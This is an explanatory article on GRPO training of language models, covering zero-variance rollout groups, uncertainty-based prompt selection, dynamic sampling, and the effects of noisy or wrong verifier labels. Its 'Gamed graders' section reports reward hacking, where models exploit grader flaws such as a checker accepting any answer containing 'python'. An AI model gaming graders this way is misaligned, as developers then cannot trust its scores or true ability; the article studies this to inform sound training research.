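# Selecting Prompts by Estimated Uncertainty and Filtering Low-Variance Rollouts in the Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

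## How group-relative training learns from a prompt

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a checker scores the answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use this method widely for mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the standard algorithms, samples several answers to the same question and compares their scores.

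When all the answers to a question get the same score, there is no difference to compare, so the computing time used to generate them produces no learning from the reward. Researchers have tried two remedies. One is to predict which questions will give mixed results before generating any answers. The other is to generate the answers first, then discard the sets in which every answer got the same score.

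### The training loop

A *prompt* is one training problem. A *rollout* is one complete answer that the model generates for it, and the G rollouts for the same prompt in one training step form a *group*. The *verifier* is the program or model that scores a rollout, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. It may run tests on code, and it usually checks only the final answer in mathematics. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a verifier that extracts the last boxed expression in the rollout, standardizes the notation and compares it with the reference answer.

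*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. With a verifier in place, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample G rollouts for each prompt from the current model.
3. Score every rollout with the verifier.
4. Convert the scores within each group into *advantages*, the weights that the rollouts receive in the update.
5. Update the parameters, making rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

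The next step samples from the updated model. The original experiments used 64 rollouts per question and a learned scoring model, but G = 8 or 16 is now the convention.

### From rewards to an update

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and p for the probability that its answer is correct. Training should raise p, so the optimiser needs the gradient of p, the direction in parameter space in which p grows fastest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, start from the standard formula for it, the policy gradient:

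∇p = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇log π(y | x) ]

Here E is the average over answers sampled from the model, R(y) is the reward for answer y, and ∇log π(y | x) is the direction that makes y more likely. The baseline b can be any number that does not depend on y. It leaves the average unchanged, but a good choice makes the estimate from a few samples much less noisy. When b is close to the average reward, training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

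An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically about as large as the model in training. GRPO does without that network and takes the average reward of the group as the baseline. It then divides by the spread of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout receives the same advantage. Strictly speaking, μ does depend on the answer, since it includes that rollout's own reward. This turns out to be harmless: as Bay and Yearick show, subtracting μ is the same as subtracting the mean of the other G − 1 rewards and multiplying by (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate absorbs.

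The full GRPO loss also includes a clipping rule, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far in one update, and a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards a reference model regardless of the reward. Many later set-ups leave out the KL penalty.

The division by σ is more contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that keeps rᵢ − μ but drops both the division by σ and a separate division by answer length. The objection is that dividing by a small σ gives extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Dropping the division doesn't help when all rewards in a group are identical, because rᵢ − μ is then zero for every rollout.

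### A batch of four prompts

Suppose a batch holds four prompts, with G = 8, and the model gets 8, 0, 4 and 1 rollouts right.

| Prompt | Correct | μ | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| B | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| D | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

For prompts A and B, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice, the code adds a tiny constant to σ, so all sixteen advantages are zero. Prompts A and B therefore gave *zero-variance groups*, while C and D gave *mixed groups*, which contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

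In prompt D, the one correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65 and each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38, so GRPO gives the rare success seven times as much weight as any single failure. For k correct rollouts in a group of G, Yoo and colleagues give the advantages as √((G−k)/k) for a success and −√(k/(G−k)) for a failure. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Some implementations, including the one Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) used in *ThinkPrior*, divide by G − 1 instead, which makes every advantage about 6% smaller at this group size.

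Half of the 32 rollouts therefore contribute nothing through the reward. With a KL penalty, prompts A and B still affect the update, but only by pulling the model towards the reference model.

Prompts C and D do not contribute equally either. Bay and Yearick prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update from a mixed group equals σ times the result of subtracting the average direction of the incorrect rollouts from that of the correct ones. The proof covers the first update on fresh rollouts and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty. The multiplier σ is 0.5 for prompt C and 0.33 for prompt D. Under Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ², which is 0.25 for C and 0.11 for D. D's multiplier is therefore about two thirds of C's in GRPO but less than half of C's in Dr. GRPO. Dividing by σ, as GRPO does, favours lopsided groups only relative to Dr. GRPO, since an evenly split group has the largest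 multiplier under both rules.

### The chance of a mixed group

The *pass rate* p of a prompt is the probability that the current model answers it correctly. It changes during training, and nobody observes it directly. When the pass rate is 0.9, all eight rollouts are correct 43% of the time, so Prompt A's eight successes do not show that p = 1.

If the rollouts are independent, all G are correct with probability p^G and all G are incorrect with probability (1−p)^G. The two outcomes exclude each other, so the chance of a mixed group is what remains:

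U(p) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

U(p) is symmetric around p = 0.5, where it peaks, and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. The values below follow from the formula. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tabulates 1 − U(p), the chance that a group has zero variance.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
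| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.570 | 0.815 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.185 | 0.337 | 0.560 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At G = 8, the curve is flat across the middle and steep near the ends. A prompt with a success rate of 0.25 gives a mixed group about nine times out of ten, nearly as often as one at 0.5, while a prompt at 0.05 gives one about one time in three. A larger G helps most near the ends. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) reports how many rollouts Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed for its first correct answer to each problem in the MATH training set. More than 28% of the problems took at least eight. The model first solved one school-level word problem about sit-ups, from another dataset, on the tenth attempt, so a group of its first eight attempts would have been all wrong.

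Raising G for every prompt is an inefficient way to avoid zero-variance groups. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with published solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts each. The expected share of zero-variance groups falls from 59% at G = 4 to 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. At those rates, a thousand rollouts yield about 70 mixed groups at G = 8 and about 13 at G = 64. They also say that no group size would help with 11.2% of the problems, because the model solved them in either none or all of its 64 attempts. That figure is probably too high, because a problem with a true pass rate of 1% has about an even chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

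A larger group also increases the size of the average update. For a prompt at p = 0.05, the average update with eight rollouts (counting zero-variance groups as zero) is 54% of the size it would be with a very large group. Reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts, compared with 11 for a prompt at p = 0.5. This is an argument for varying G between prompts, which Moradi Kalarde and colleagues do while holding the total number of rollouts fixed.

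### How often real groups are mixed

Yoo and colleagues logged the outcomes of ordinary GRPO training for three sizes of the Qwen3-Base model, using 256 mathematics prompts per step and G = 8. For comparison, they also tested the untrained models on 5,000 of the training prompts. Each cell in the table shows the share of groups before training, followed by the average share over the first 200 steps.

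| Model size | Mixed | All wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.7% → 33.8% | 74.2% → 61.5% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| 1.7B | 36.7% → 44.0% | 63.3% → 47.4% | 0.0% → 8.6% |
| 4B | 50.5% → 48.8% | 49.5% → 30.1% | 0.0% → 21.1% |

Even the largest of the three models wasted slightly more than half of its groups. Nearly all of the 0.6B model's wasted groups were all wrong, whereas about two fifths of the 4B model's were all correct. Almost none of the 4B model's groups were all correct at the outset, so training created these. Training also moved many other prompts out of the 4B model's all-wrong column, so the share of mixed groups hardly changed.

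Other measurements at G = 8 are similar. Ellison and colleagues drew prompts uniformly from a different set of mathematics problems and found that 45.8% of groups were mixed for a 1.7B model and 53.4% for a 4B model. On logic puzzles, the shares were 37.2% and 42.8%. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that, in a run on MATH, 58.77% of 16,882 training steps produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. *DAPO* (2025) likewise found that the number of all-correct prompts kept growing during training, which leaves fewer prompts contributing to each update and makes the gradient noisier.

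These are small models working mostly on mathematics, and the shares depend on how well the prompts match the model's ability. A stronger model would probably produce more all-correct groups on the same prompts, and harder prompts would shift the balance back towards all-wrong groups.

Prompts also differ in how often they give a mixed group, which the averages don't show. In the experiments of *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), again with G = 8, a prompt from the hardest class gave a mixed group on only 2.14 steps per run on average, against 5.26 for an easy prompt. When a hard prompt did give a mixed group, dividing by σ scaled its rewards up by about 17% more than an easy prompt's, but hard prompts still had less influence because they gave mixed groups so much less often.

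### Before or after generation

Generating the rollouts takes most of the training time. In the ordinary GRPO runs that Yoo and colleagues used as their baseline, parameter updates took between 9% and 21% of each step's time, and generation took most of the rest. It therefore matters a good deal where in the training loop a method is applied.

*Post-generation filtering* removes zero-variance groups after the verifier has scored the rollouts. The rewards are known by then, so these groups can be identified with certainty, but the computing time has already been used. Replacing the discarded groups takes more computation. Dynamic sampling, the filter in the DAPO method, keeps generating rollouts until the batch is full of mixed groups. *LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it generated more than twice as many rollouts as plain GRPO over the same training runs.

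*Pre-generation selection* acts between the first and second steps of the loop. The trainer draws more candidate prompts than it needs and generates rollouts only for those most likely to produce a mixed group. This can save the compute needed to generate rollouts for the other prompts. But p is unknown at that point, so the trainer must rely on a prediction based on the prompt's earlier results or some other source, and a wrong prediction can leave a useful prompt untried.

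## What it means for a prompt to be uncertain

Papers on prompt selection often describe the prompts they choose as those the model is most uncertain about. "Uncertain" has at least four meanings in this literature. A prompt can be uncertain in one sense and not in another, so two methods that select for uncertainty may pick quite different prompts.

### Four quantities called uncertainty

*Reward variance* measures how much the rewards differ between rollouts of the same prompt. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is p(1−p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DARE*, centre their sampling rule on p = 0.5 for this reason, though every prompt keeps some chance of selection. In tasks with several turns and partial credit, the usual measure is the standard deviation of the total rewards, or returns, R₁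 to R_G:

σ = √( (1/G) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − μ)² )

*Answer disagreement* measures how far the model's final answers differ from one another, and needs no verifier. If qₐ is the share of rollouts that end in answer a, the entropy of the answers is

H = − Σₐ qₐ log qₐ

which is zero when all the rollouts agree. A simpler measure is the majority share m, the largest of the qₐ. In R-Zero, one model writes questions for another to practise on, and the question-writer earns 1 − 2|m − ½|, a formula that *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets out before warning that it is an unreliable guide to learning tool use. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) instead filters questions partly by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers. The choice of measure matters. Eight rollouts with eight different answers have the highest entropy possible for a group of that size, but R-Zero's formula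 gives them only 0.25 out of 1.

*Model confidence* is the model's own estimate of its chance of success. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, train a model to state a number s between 0 and 1 before it answers, with the reward

r = −(s − p̂)²

where p̂ is the share of correct rollouts in the group. The average penalty is roughly (s − p)² + p(1−p)/G. The model can't change the second term by stating a different number, so it does best by stating its true pass rate. Without such training, stated confidence is poor. The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct answered 13.79% of mathematics questions correctly, with an average gap of 0.77 between confidence and accuracy. For the 3B version, training on mathematics alone cut the gap from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions. The statement takes about ten tokens, far fewer than a full rollout.

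Confidence can also come from token probabilities, for instance the average probability that the model gives to the first T tokens of its answer:

c = (1/T) Σₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Li and colleagues tested the same average over the words of the question and found that it predicts correctness poorly, because it mostly reflects how familiar the language is. An outcome can also be predictable when the model's confidence is low. A model that correctly puts its chance of success at 0.05 will fail nearly every time, so a trainer looking for mixed groups wants prompts with s near 0.5.

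*Ignorance of the pass rate* belongs to the trainer, not the model. Suppose the trainer starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then sees k correct answers in n attempts. The best estimate of p and its standard deviation are

p̄ = (k + 1)/(n + 2)  and  √( p̄(1 − p̄)/(n + 3) )

The standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as long as p stays fixed. But training changes p, so old observations become less useful, and new ones take a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues put the error of a fresh measurement with eight rollouts at about 0.17. Some selectors favor prompts with this kind of uncertainty. The one Liang and colleagues built explores prompts whose usefulness is still unknown, and is also designed to keep the share of mixed groups high.

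Four invented prompts show how these quantities come apart. The first three have a history of 100 attempts, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

| Prompt | Reward variance | Answer entropy | Stated confidence | Standard deviation of the pass-rate estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| A different wrong answer every time | 0 | 4.61 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
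| Correct half the time, otherwise one particular wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| New prompt with no history | unknown | unknown | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Without a reference answer, a prompt to which the model always gives the same wrong answer looks just like one it has mastered. This is a problem for methods that use the majority answer as the label. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) cites R-Zero's finding that the accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, and adds a reward for disagreement between models. For example, if two copies of a Qwen model answer A ten times out of ten and a Llama model always answers B, each model's answers are consistent, but the Llama model disagrees with the Qwen copies. The version with this reward scored 1.34 points higher on average on three sets of competition problems and 0.60 points lower on school-level word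 problems. It also had an extra round of training for the question-writer, so the gain may not all come from the new reward.

The last two prompts in the table have the same best estimate, p̄ = 0.5, and the variance of the next reward is 0.25 for both. That variance has two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1−p)] + Var(p)

For the prompt with 100 attempts, the two parts of the variance are 0.248 and 0.002, so almost all of it comes from the model's behaviour. For the new prompt they are 0.167 and 0.083, so a third comes from the trainer's uncertainty about p. With eight rollouts, the half-solved prompt gives a mixed group about 99% of the time. For the new prompt, the probability is 78%, averaged over the possible values of p.

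### The argument from active learning

The case for training on uncertain examples comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the model chooses which examples people label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the simplest strategy as requesting a label for the example about which the model is least sure. For a yes-or-no question, this is the example with a predicted probability nearest 0.5. In one demonstration, a program learned to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. After 30 labels, its accuracy was 0.810 with this strategy and 0.730 with randomly chosen posts.

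Carried over to GRPO, the argument runs:

1. The examples about which a model is uncertain are the most informative.
2. Reward variance measures how uncertain the model is about a prompt.
3. Training should therefore concentrate on prompts with high reward variance.

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) states the conclusion directly and supports it with a theorem. For rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty, the size of the gradient from one prompt is at most Mσ, where M limits how strongly the parameters can affect any rollout's probability ratio. This agrees with the multiplier σ that Bay and Yearick derived. But the theorem only limits the size of the update and doesn't show whether the update improves the model on anything else. It gives a good reason to avoid zero-variance groups, but it doesn't show that the model learns more from a prompt at p = 0.5 than from one at p = 0.2.

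The first premise already had known exceptions in active learning. Settles warns that a learner can waste its queries on outliers, which are uncertain or would change the model a great deal but resemble little else in the data. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna et al., 2021) reports this problem in tests of eight selection methods with five models on four sets of questions about images. The methods mostly did no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse. They tended to select questions that the models could not learn to answer, such as those that required outside knowledge or reading text in the picture. Removing such questions from the pool improved the methods' results.

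The second premise is weaker, because it changes what "uncertain" means. In active learning the model doesn't know the label, and asking for it settles the matter. Reward variance doesn't go away with more observations: a trainer who knows that p is exactly 0.5 still sees a variance of 0.25. Part of that variance may also have nothing to do with the model. Settles divides a learner's expected error into noise in the labels, bias from the type of model, and variance from limited data, and points out that the learner can do nothing about the noise. Rewards allow a similar division:

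Var(R) = Var( E[R | y] ) + E[ Var(R | y) ]

The first term comes from differences between rollouts in their average reward, E[R | y]. The second comes from random variation in the reward for the same rollout. Only E[R | y] affects the expected policy gradient, so the second term adds only noise to the gradient. GRPO normally scores each rollout once, so the measured variance combines both terms.

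A small group also makes the advantage noisy. At p = 0.5 with eight rollouts, a correct rollout gets an advantage of 1 if four of the eight are correct but 1.73 if only two are. *MaPP* (2026) calls this composition noise and replaces the observed advantage with its average value given the reward and the prompt's difficulty.

Some researchers distinguish between the different senses of uncertainty. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) treats difficulty and entropy as separate quantities. It found that, at a given level of entropy, prompts of intermediate difficulty were more useful than very easy or very hard ones, and it looks for prompts that are both learnable and uncertain.

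### Variance from luck and noise

A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a pass rate of 0.25. At G = 8, the question gives a mixed group 90% of the time, just as often as a problem that the model solves by sound reasoning on a quarter of its attempts. Training then reinforces whatever text came before the correct letter. The model may memorise the letter, but it is hard to see what else it could learn. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

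Selection by majority share has the same weakness. *V-Zero* (2026) trains on multiple-choice questions about images and keeps those with a majority share between 0.3 and 0.8. With four options and eight samples, a question that the model answered by pure guessing would pass that filter about 96% of the time.

An erratic verifier can make an easy prompt look useful. If the model always solves a problem but the verifier randomly rejects one correct answer in ten, the apparent pass rate is 0.9, and 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain both passes and failures. When seven rollouts pass and one fails, GRPO gives the rejected rollout an advantage of −2.65, although its answer is also correct. These errors cancel out over many groups, but the affected groups take up places in the batch and make the update noisier.

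Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, express the damage from random errors as a single factor. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers shrinks to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A verifier that assigns rewards by a fair coin toss has J = 0, so a model can learn nothing from it. But every prompt would have a reward variance of 0.25, the highest possible, so a selector that relies on variance would rate the whole training set as ideal.

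Ordinary training can tolerate many random reward errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on the MATH-500 benchmark with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. The pattern of errors also matters. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues that the survey covers, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A plausible explanation is that flipping single rewards can turn a zero-variance group into a mixed one, which flipping the whole group never does. None of these results covers training that also selects for variance. Selection would probably increase the harm from errors on easy prompts, since it favours prompts that only look mixed because of those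 errors.

Real verifiers often err in more regular ways. In an audit that the survey describes, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A model that alternates between "1/2" and "0.5" can therefore produce a group with mixed rewards even though every answer is right. The update then teaches the model a format rather than mathematics, though the format may be worth learning once.

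Randomness can also come from the model's environment. If success depends on a coin toss, the reward variance is 0.25 no matter what the model does or how long it trains. The grid game FrozenLake allows a controlled test of this because the player can slip at random. The test is described below with the filters that favour variable rewards.

Continuous rewards pose a further difficulty, because uniformly bad answers rarely get identical scores. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise paragraphs of scientific papers. The reward depended on the probability the model assigned to the reference revision after its own reasoning. In some groups no response made a meaningful revision, yet the responses still received different advantages, because dividing by a small σ magnifies small differences in reward. Training eventually collapsed. Xu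 and colleagues filter out low-variance groups and also reject any group whose answers fail a set of yes-or-no criteria.

### Wrong reference answers

Suppose the answer to a problem is 12 but the answer key has 15. If the model never answers 15, every rollout fails and the group's rewards have zero variance. If it answers 15 in three of eight rollouts and 12 in the other five, GRPO gives each wrong answer (15) an advantage of +1.29 and each correct answer (12) an advantage of −0.77.

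In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label inactive if the model never produces it and active if it sometimes does. An inactive label wastes rollouts, while an active one trains the model towards the error. A filter on reward variance therefore removes inactive labels but keeps active ones.

This can raise the share of wrong labels in the training data. Suppose 10% of prompts have active wrong labels and give mixed groups 90% of the time, while the other prompts do so 45% of the time. After the trainer discards the zero-variance groups, about 18% of the remaining labels are wrong. If all the wrong labels were inactive, the filter would remove them all. The effect of a variance filter therefore depends on where the errors in the answer key come from. Random typing errors will mostly be inactive, but wrong labels generated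 by a similar model are likely to be active, since they are mistakes that such models make.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this harder case. They collected wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems and removed the 16.4% that turned out to be correct or otherwise unusable. They then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, all with wrong labels, using 16 rollouts per prompt. The model's average training reward was 149% higher than with clean labels, because it already tended to give those wrong answers, but its accuracy on MATH-500 was 9 points lower.

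Zhu and Kang then mixed in correct labels until half were wrong, and compared GRPO with five variants. Two of these, DAPO and truncated importance sampling (TIS), used dynamic sampling, which they thought might filter out some of the errors. It made no clear difference. No variant beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels. None had a higher pass@k than plain GRPO on the same data.

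This is direct evidence that discarding zero-variance groups doesn't repair active label errors. It doesn't show that the filter makes them worse, because DAPO and TIS also changed the clipping rule and no run changed the filter alone. The experiment also didn't include pre-generation selection. By inference, the same reasoning should apply there, since a predictor trained on past rewards would learn to select prompts with active label errors.

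The effect of a moderate number of wrong labels is less clear. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and found that results in most settings stayed close to the clean run with up to 30% wrong. Above 30%, the effect depended on the model and the subject. Qwen models tolerated 70% on mathematics and science, while Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, deteriorated at 50%. Error rates this high occur in practice. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used set of database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62%).

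Answer disagreement can help where reward variance is misleading. Yang and colleagues propose replacing a label with the model's majority answer when that answer has stayed the same and its share has been rising. When they tried this on 800 problems, half with inactive wrong labels, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 36.1% to 44.9%. It also helped with active labels.

### Gamed graders

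A model can also earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) built a simple case in which the model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A response with the right last pair earns the same reward whether or not the other pairs are correct. If four of eight rollouts earn the reward through this flaw and the other four fail, the reward variance is 0.25, the same as with four correct solutions.

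The consequences can be much worse than those of random noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Language models used as graders have flaws of this kind too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured what share of the criteria newly credited to a model during training were credited wrongly. Gupta and Joshi report that this share grew from 39% to 65% with a weak grader on medical questions. It didn't grow with a stronger grader, though that grader still credited some criteria wrongly.

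Selecting for variance would probably concentrate training on an exploit while the model is learning it. A prompt has zero variance when the exploit never occurs on it or always works, but it looks ideal for training when the exploit works only some of the time. A single prompt's variance also can't show whether the exploit will spread. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained models with a verifier that accepted certain wrong answers, and varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer. Exploits shared by many prompts grew, while those shared by few tended to die out, even though the overall rate of wrongly accepted answers was the same.

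Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, draws the opposite conclusion, that the learner should trust the reward less when uncertainty is high. The method reduces the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators score the same action differently. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robot control, but these experiments did not involve language models. The method also assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest. This assumption fails when a grader accepts the same bad answer every time, because repeated scoring would show no disagreement.

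## Discarding groups with identical rewards after generation

A zero-variance group has zero reward gradient, so whether discarding such groups changes the update depends on what the trainer replaces them with and on what other terms the loss contains.

### How dynamic sampling works

Dynamic sampling replaces the discarded groups with new ones. In *DAPO*, one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and generate G rollouts for each with the current model.
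2. Score the rollouts.
3. Discard every group whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and add the mixed groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than N groups, return to step 1 without updating the model.
5. Otherwise, compute the advantages and update the parameters.

The original run used 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts per prompt, with no KL penalty.

The trainer generates about 1/Ū groups for each one it keeps, where Ū is the average of U(p) over the prompts drawn. At the average shares of mixed groups that Yoo and colleagues measured, that is about two groups for their 4B model and three for their 0.6B model. The number can be higher because the algorithm draws whole batches. If it needs 512 mixed groups, draws 512 groups per batch, and 45% of them are mixed, it has about 230 after the first batch and 461 after the second, so it draws a third and ends up with 691.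 Unless the trainer uses the surplus, it has generated three groups for each one it needed, instead of the expected 2.2.

*DAPO* reports that the extra generation hardly affected total training time, partly because the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score. In a system where every update waits for the longest answer, the extra rollouts also partly use processor time that would otherwise be idle.

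The second reason depends on how the system divides its work. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) gave each generating processor a fixed share of the prompts. A processor with many zero-variance groups would have had to keep sampling to replace them while the others waited. So when they reproduced the DAPO recipe for comparison, they started with a larger batch of 80 prompts and dropped the zero-variance groups without replacing them. This left more than 48 groups, the batch size of their own recipe.

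### What dropping a group changes

Suppose a batch has N groups, of which M are mixed, and gᵢ is the reward gradient from group i. Plain GRPO averages over all N groups, while a filter that drops the others without replacement averages over M:

plain: (1/N) Σ gᵢ  filtered: (1/M) Σ gᵢ

Both sums contain the same M non-zero terms, so the two gradients point in the same direction and the filtered one is N/M times as long. If half the groups have zero variance, the unfiltered gradient is half as long as the filtered one. Zhai and Wang (2026) call this shrinkage "dilution" in *Selective Rollout*.

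A longer gradient doesn't necessarily produce a longer step, because most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If the filter doubles every gradient, it also doubles the running average, and the two effects cancel. A constant factor then affects training only through details such as a cap on the gradient's length.

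The cancellation is incomplete when the share of mixed groups changes from batch to batch. Without the filter, a batch with 10 mixed groups out of 48 moves the model less than a batch with 40. With the filter, both batches get about the same total weight, so each of the 10 groups counts about four times as much as each of the 40, and the noisier batch gains influence.

Refilling also raises the number of mixed groups from M to N. If 45% of groups are mixed, the update averages over 2.2 times as many mixed groups, which cuts its random error by about a third. But plain GRPO with a batch 2.2 times as large would generate the same number of rollouts and reduce the error by about the same amount. Khatri and colleagues left refilling out of their account of the DAPO loss because it has a similar effect to using a larger batch.

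Their own results suggest that this effect can be useful. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 lifted the asymptote of their fitted pass-rate curve from 0.610 to 0.645, though the larger batch needed about four times as much computation to reach the curve's midpoint. A comparison between dynamic sampling and GRPO at the same nominal batch size therefore mixes the effect of the filter with that of a larger batch.

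### Refilling and the weight of each prompt

Dynamic sampling does not, in expectation, shift training towards prompts near p = 0.5, even though they pass the filter more often than very easy or very hard ones. This holds as long as the loss has no KL or entropy term and the draws are independent.

Let d(x) be the probability of drawing prompt x, U(x) its chance of giving a mixed group, and g(x) its average reward gradient per group, with zero-variance groups counted as zero. The expected gradient in plain GRPO is

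Σₓ d(x) g(x)

The filter changes two things. First, prompt x now makes up a share d(x)U(x)/Ū of the groups in the batch. Second, the average gradient of its remaining groups rises to g(x)/U(x), because the filter has removed the zeros from the average. Multiplying the two gives

Σₓ [ d(x)U(x)/Ū ] · [ g(x)/U(x) ] = (1/Ū) Σₓ d(x) g(x)

U(x) cancels. Every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor, 1/Ū, and the relative weights stay as they were.

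If two prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05 are drawn equally often with G = 8, their chances of producing a mixed group are 0.992 and 0.337, so about 75% of the kept groups come from the first prompt and 25% from the second. But the average gradient of a kept group is 1.01 times the unfiltered average for the first prompt and 2.97 times for the second, so both prompts' contributions are about 1.5 times as large as without filtering.

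Ordinary shuffled passes through the training set nearly meet the condition on draws, since each prompt gets one attempt per pass whatever its result. However, at a mixed share of 45%, discarding makes the trainer use 2.2 times as many prompts for the same number of updates, so it starts repeating a small training set sooner.

The result concerns the average gradient and doesn't cover how a less noisy gradient may affect Adam or clipping. It also fails for several common variants of the filter.

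*Pass-rate bands.* Some filters keep only groups whose observed pass rate falls within a chosen range, which also discards some groups with a non-zero gradient. Suppose a trainer keeps groups with two to six correct rollouts out of eight. Under the multiplier σ that Bay and Yearick derived, a prompt at p = 0.5 retains 96% of its expected weight, but one at p = 0.1 retains only 40%. Filters that remove groups with low but non-zero variance, the subject of the next section, also change the weights.

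*Permanent removal.* Khatri and colleagues exclude a prompt from all later passes once its recorded pass rate reaches 0.9. With their 16 rollouts, a prompt at exactly 0.9 would still give a group with mixed rewards about four times in five.

If the trainer fills the buffer with whichever mixed-reward groups finish first, it favours prompts with short answers. Harder problems often need longer answers, so this would probably shift training towards easier problems.

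If the loss includes a KL penalty and the filter removes the whole loss for a zero-variance group, it removes the KL term too. Relative to the reward gradient, this multiplies the pull towards the reference model on prompt x by roughly U(x). At G = 8, the pull falls to about a third of its unfiltered strength on a prompt with p = 0.95, and to zero on a prompt that the model always solves.

### Tests of the filter

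*DAPO* reports the largest gain. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after training with plain GRPO. Four changes to clipping, loss averaging and the treatment of overlong answers raised this to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%.

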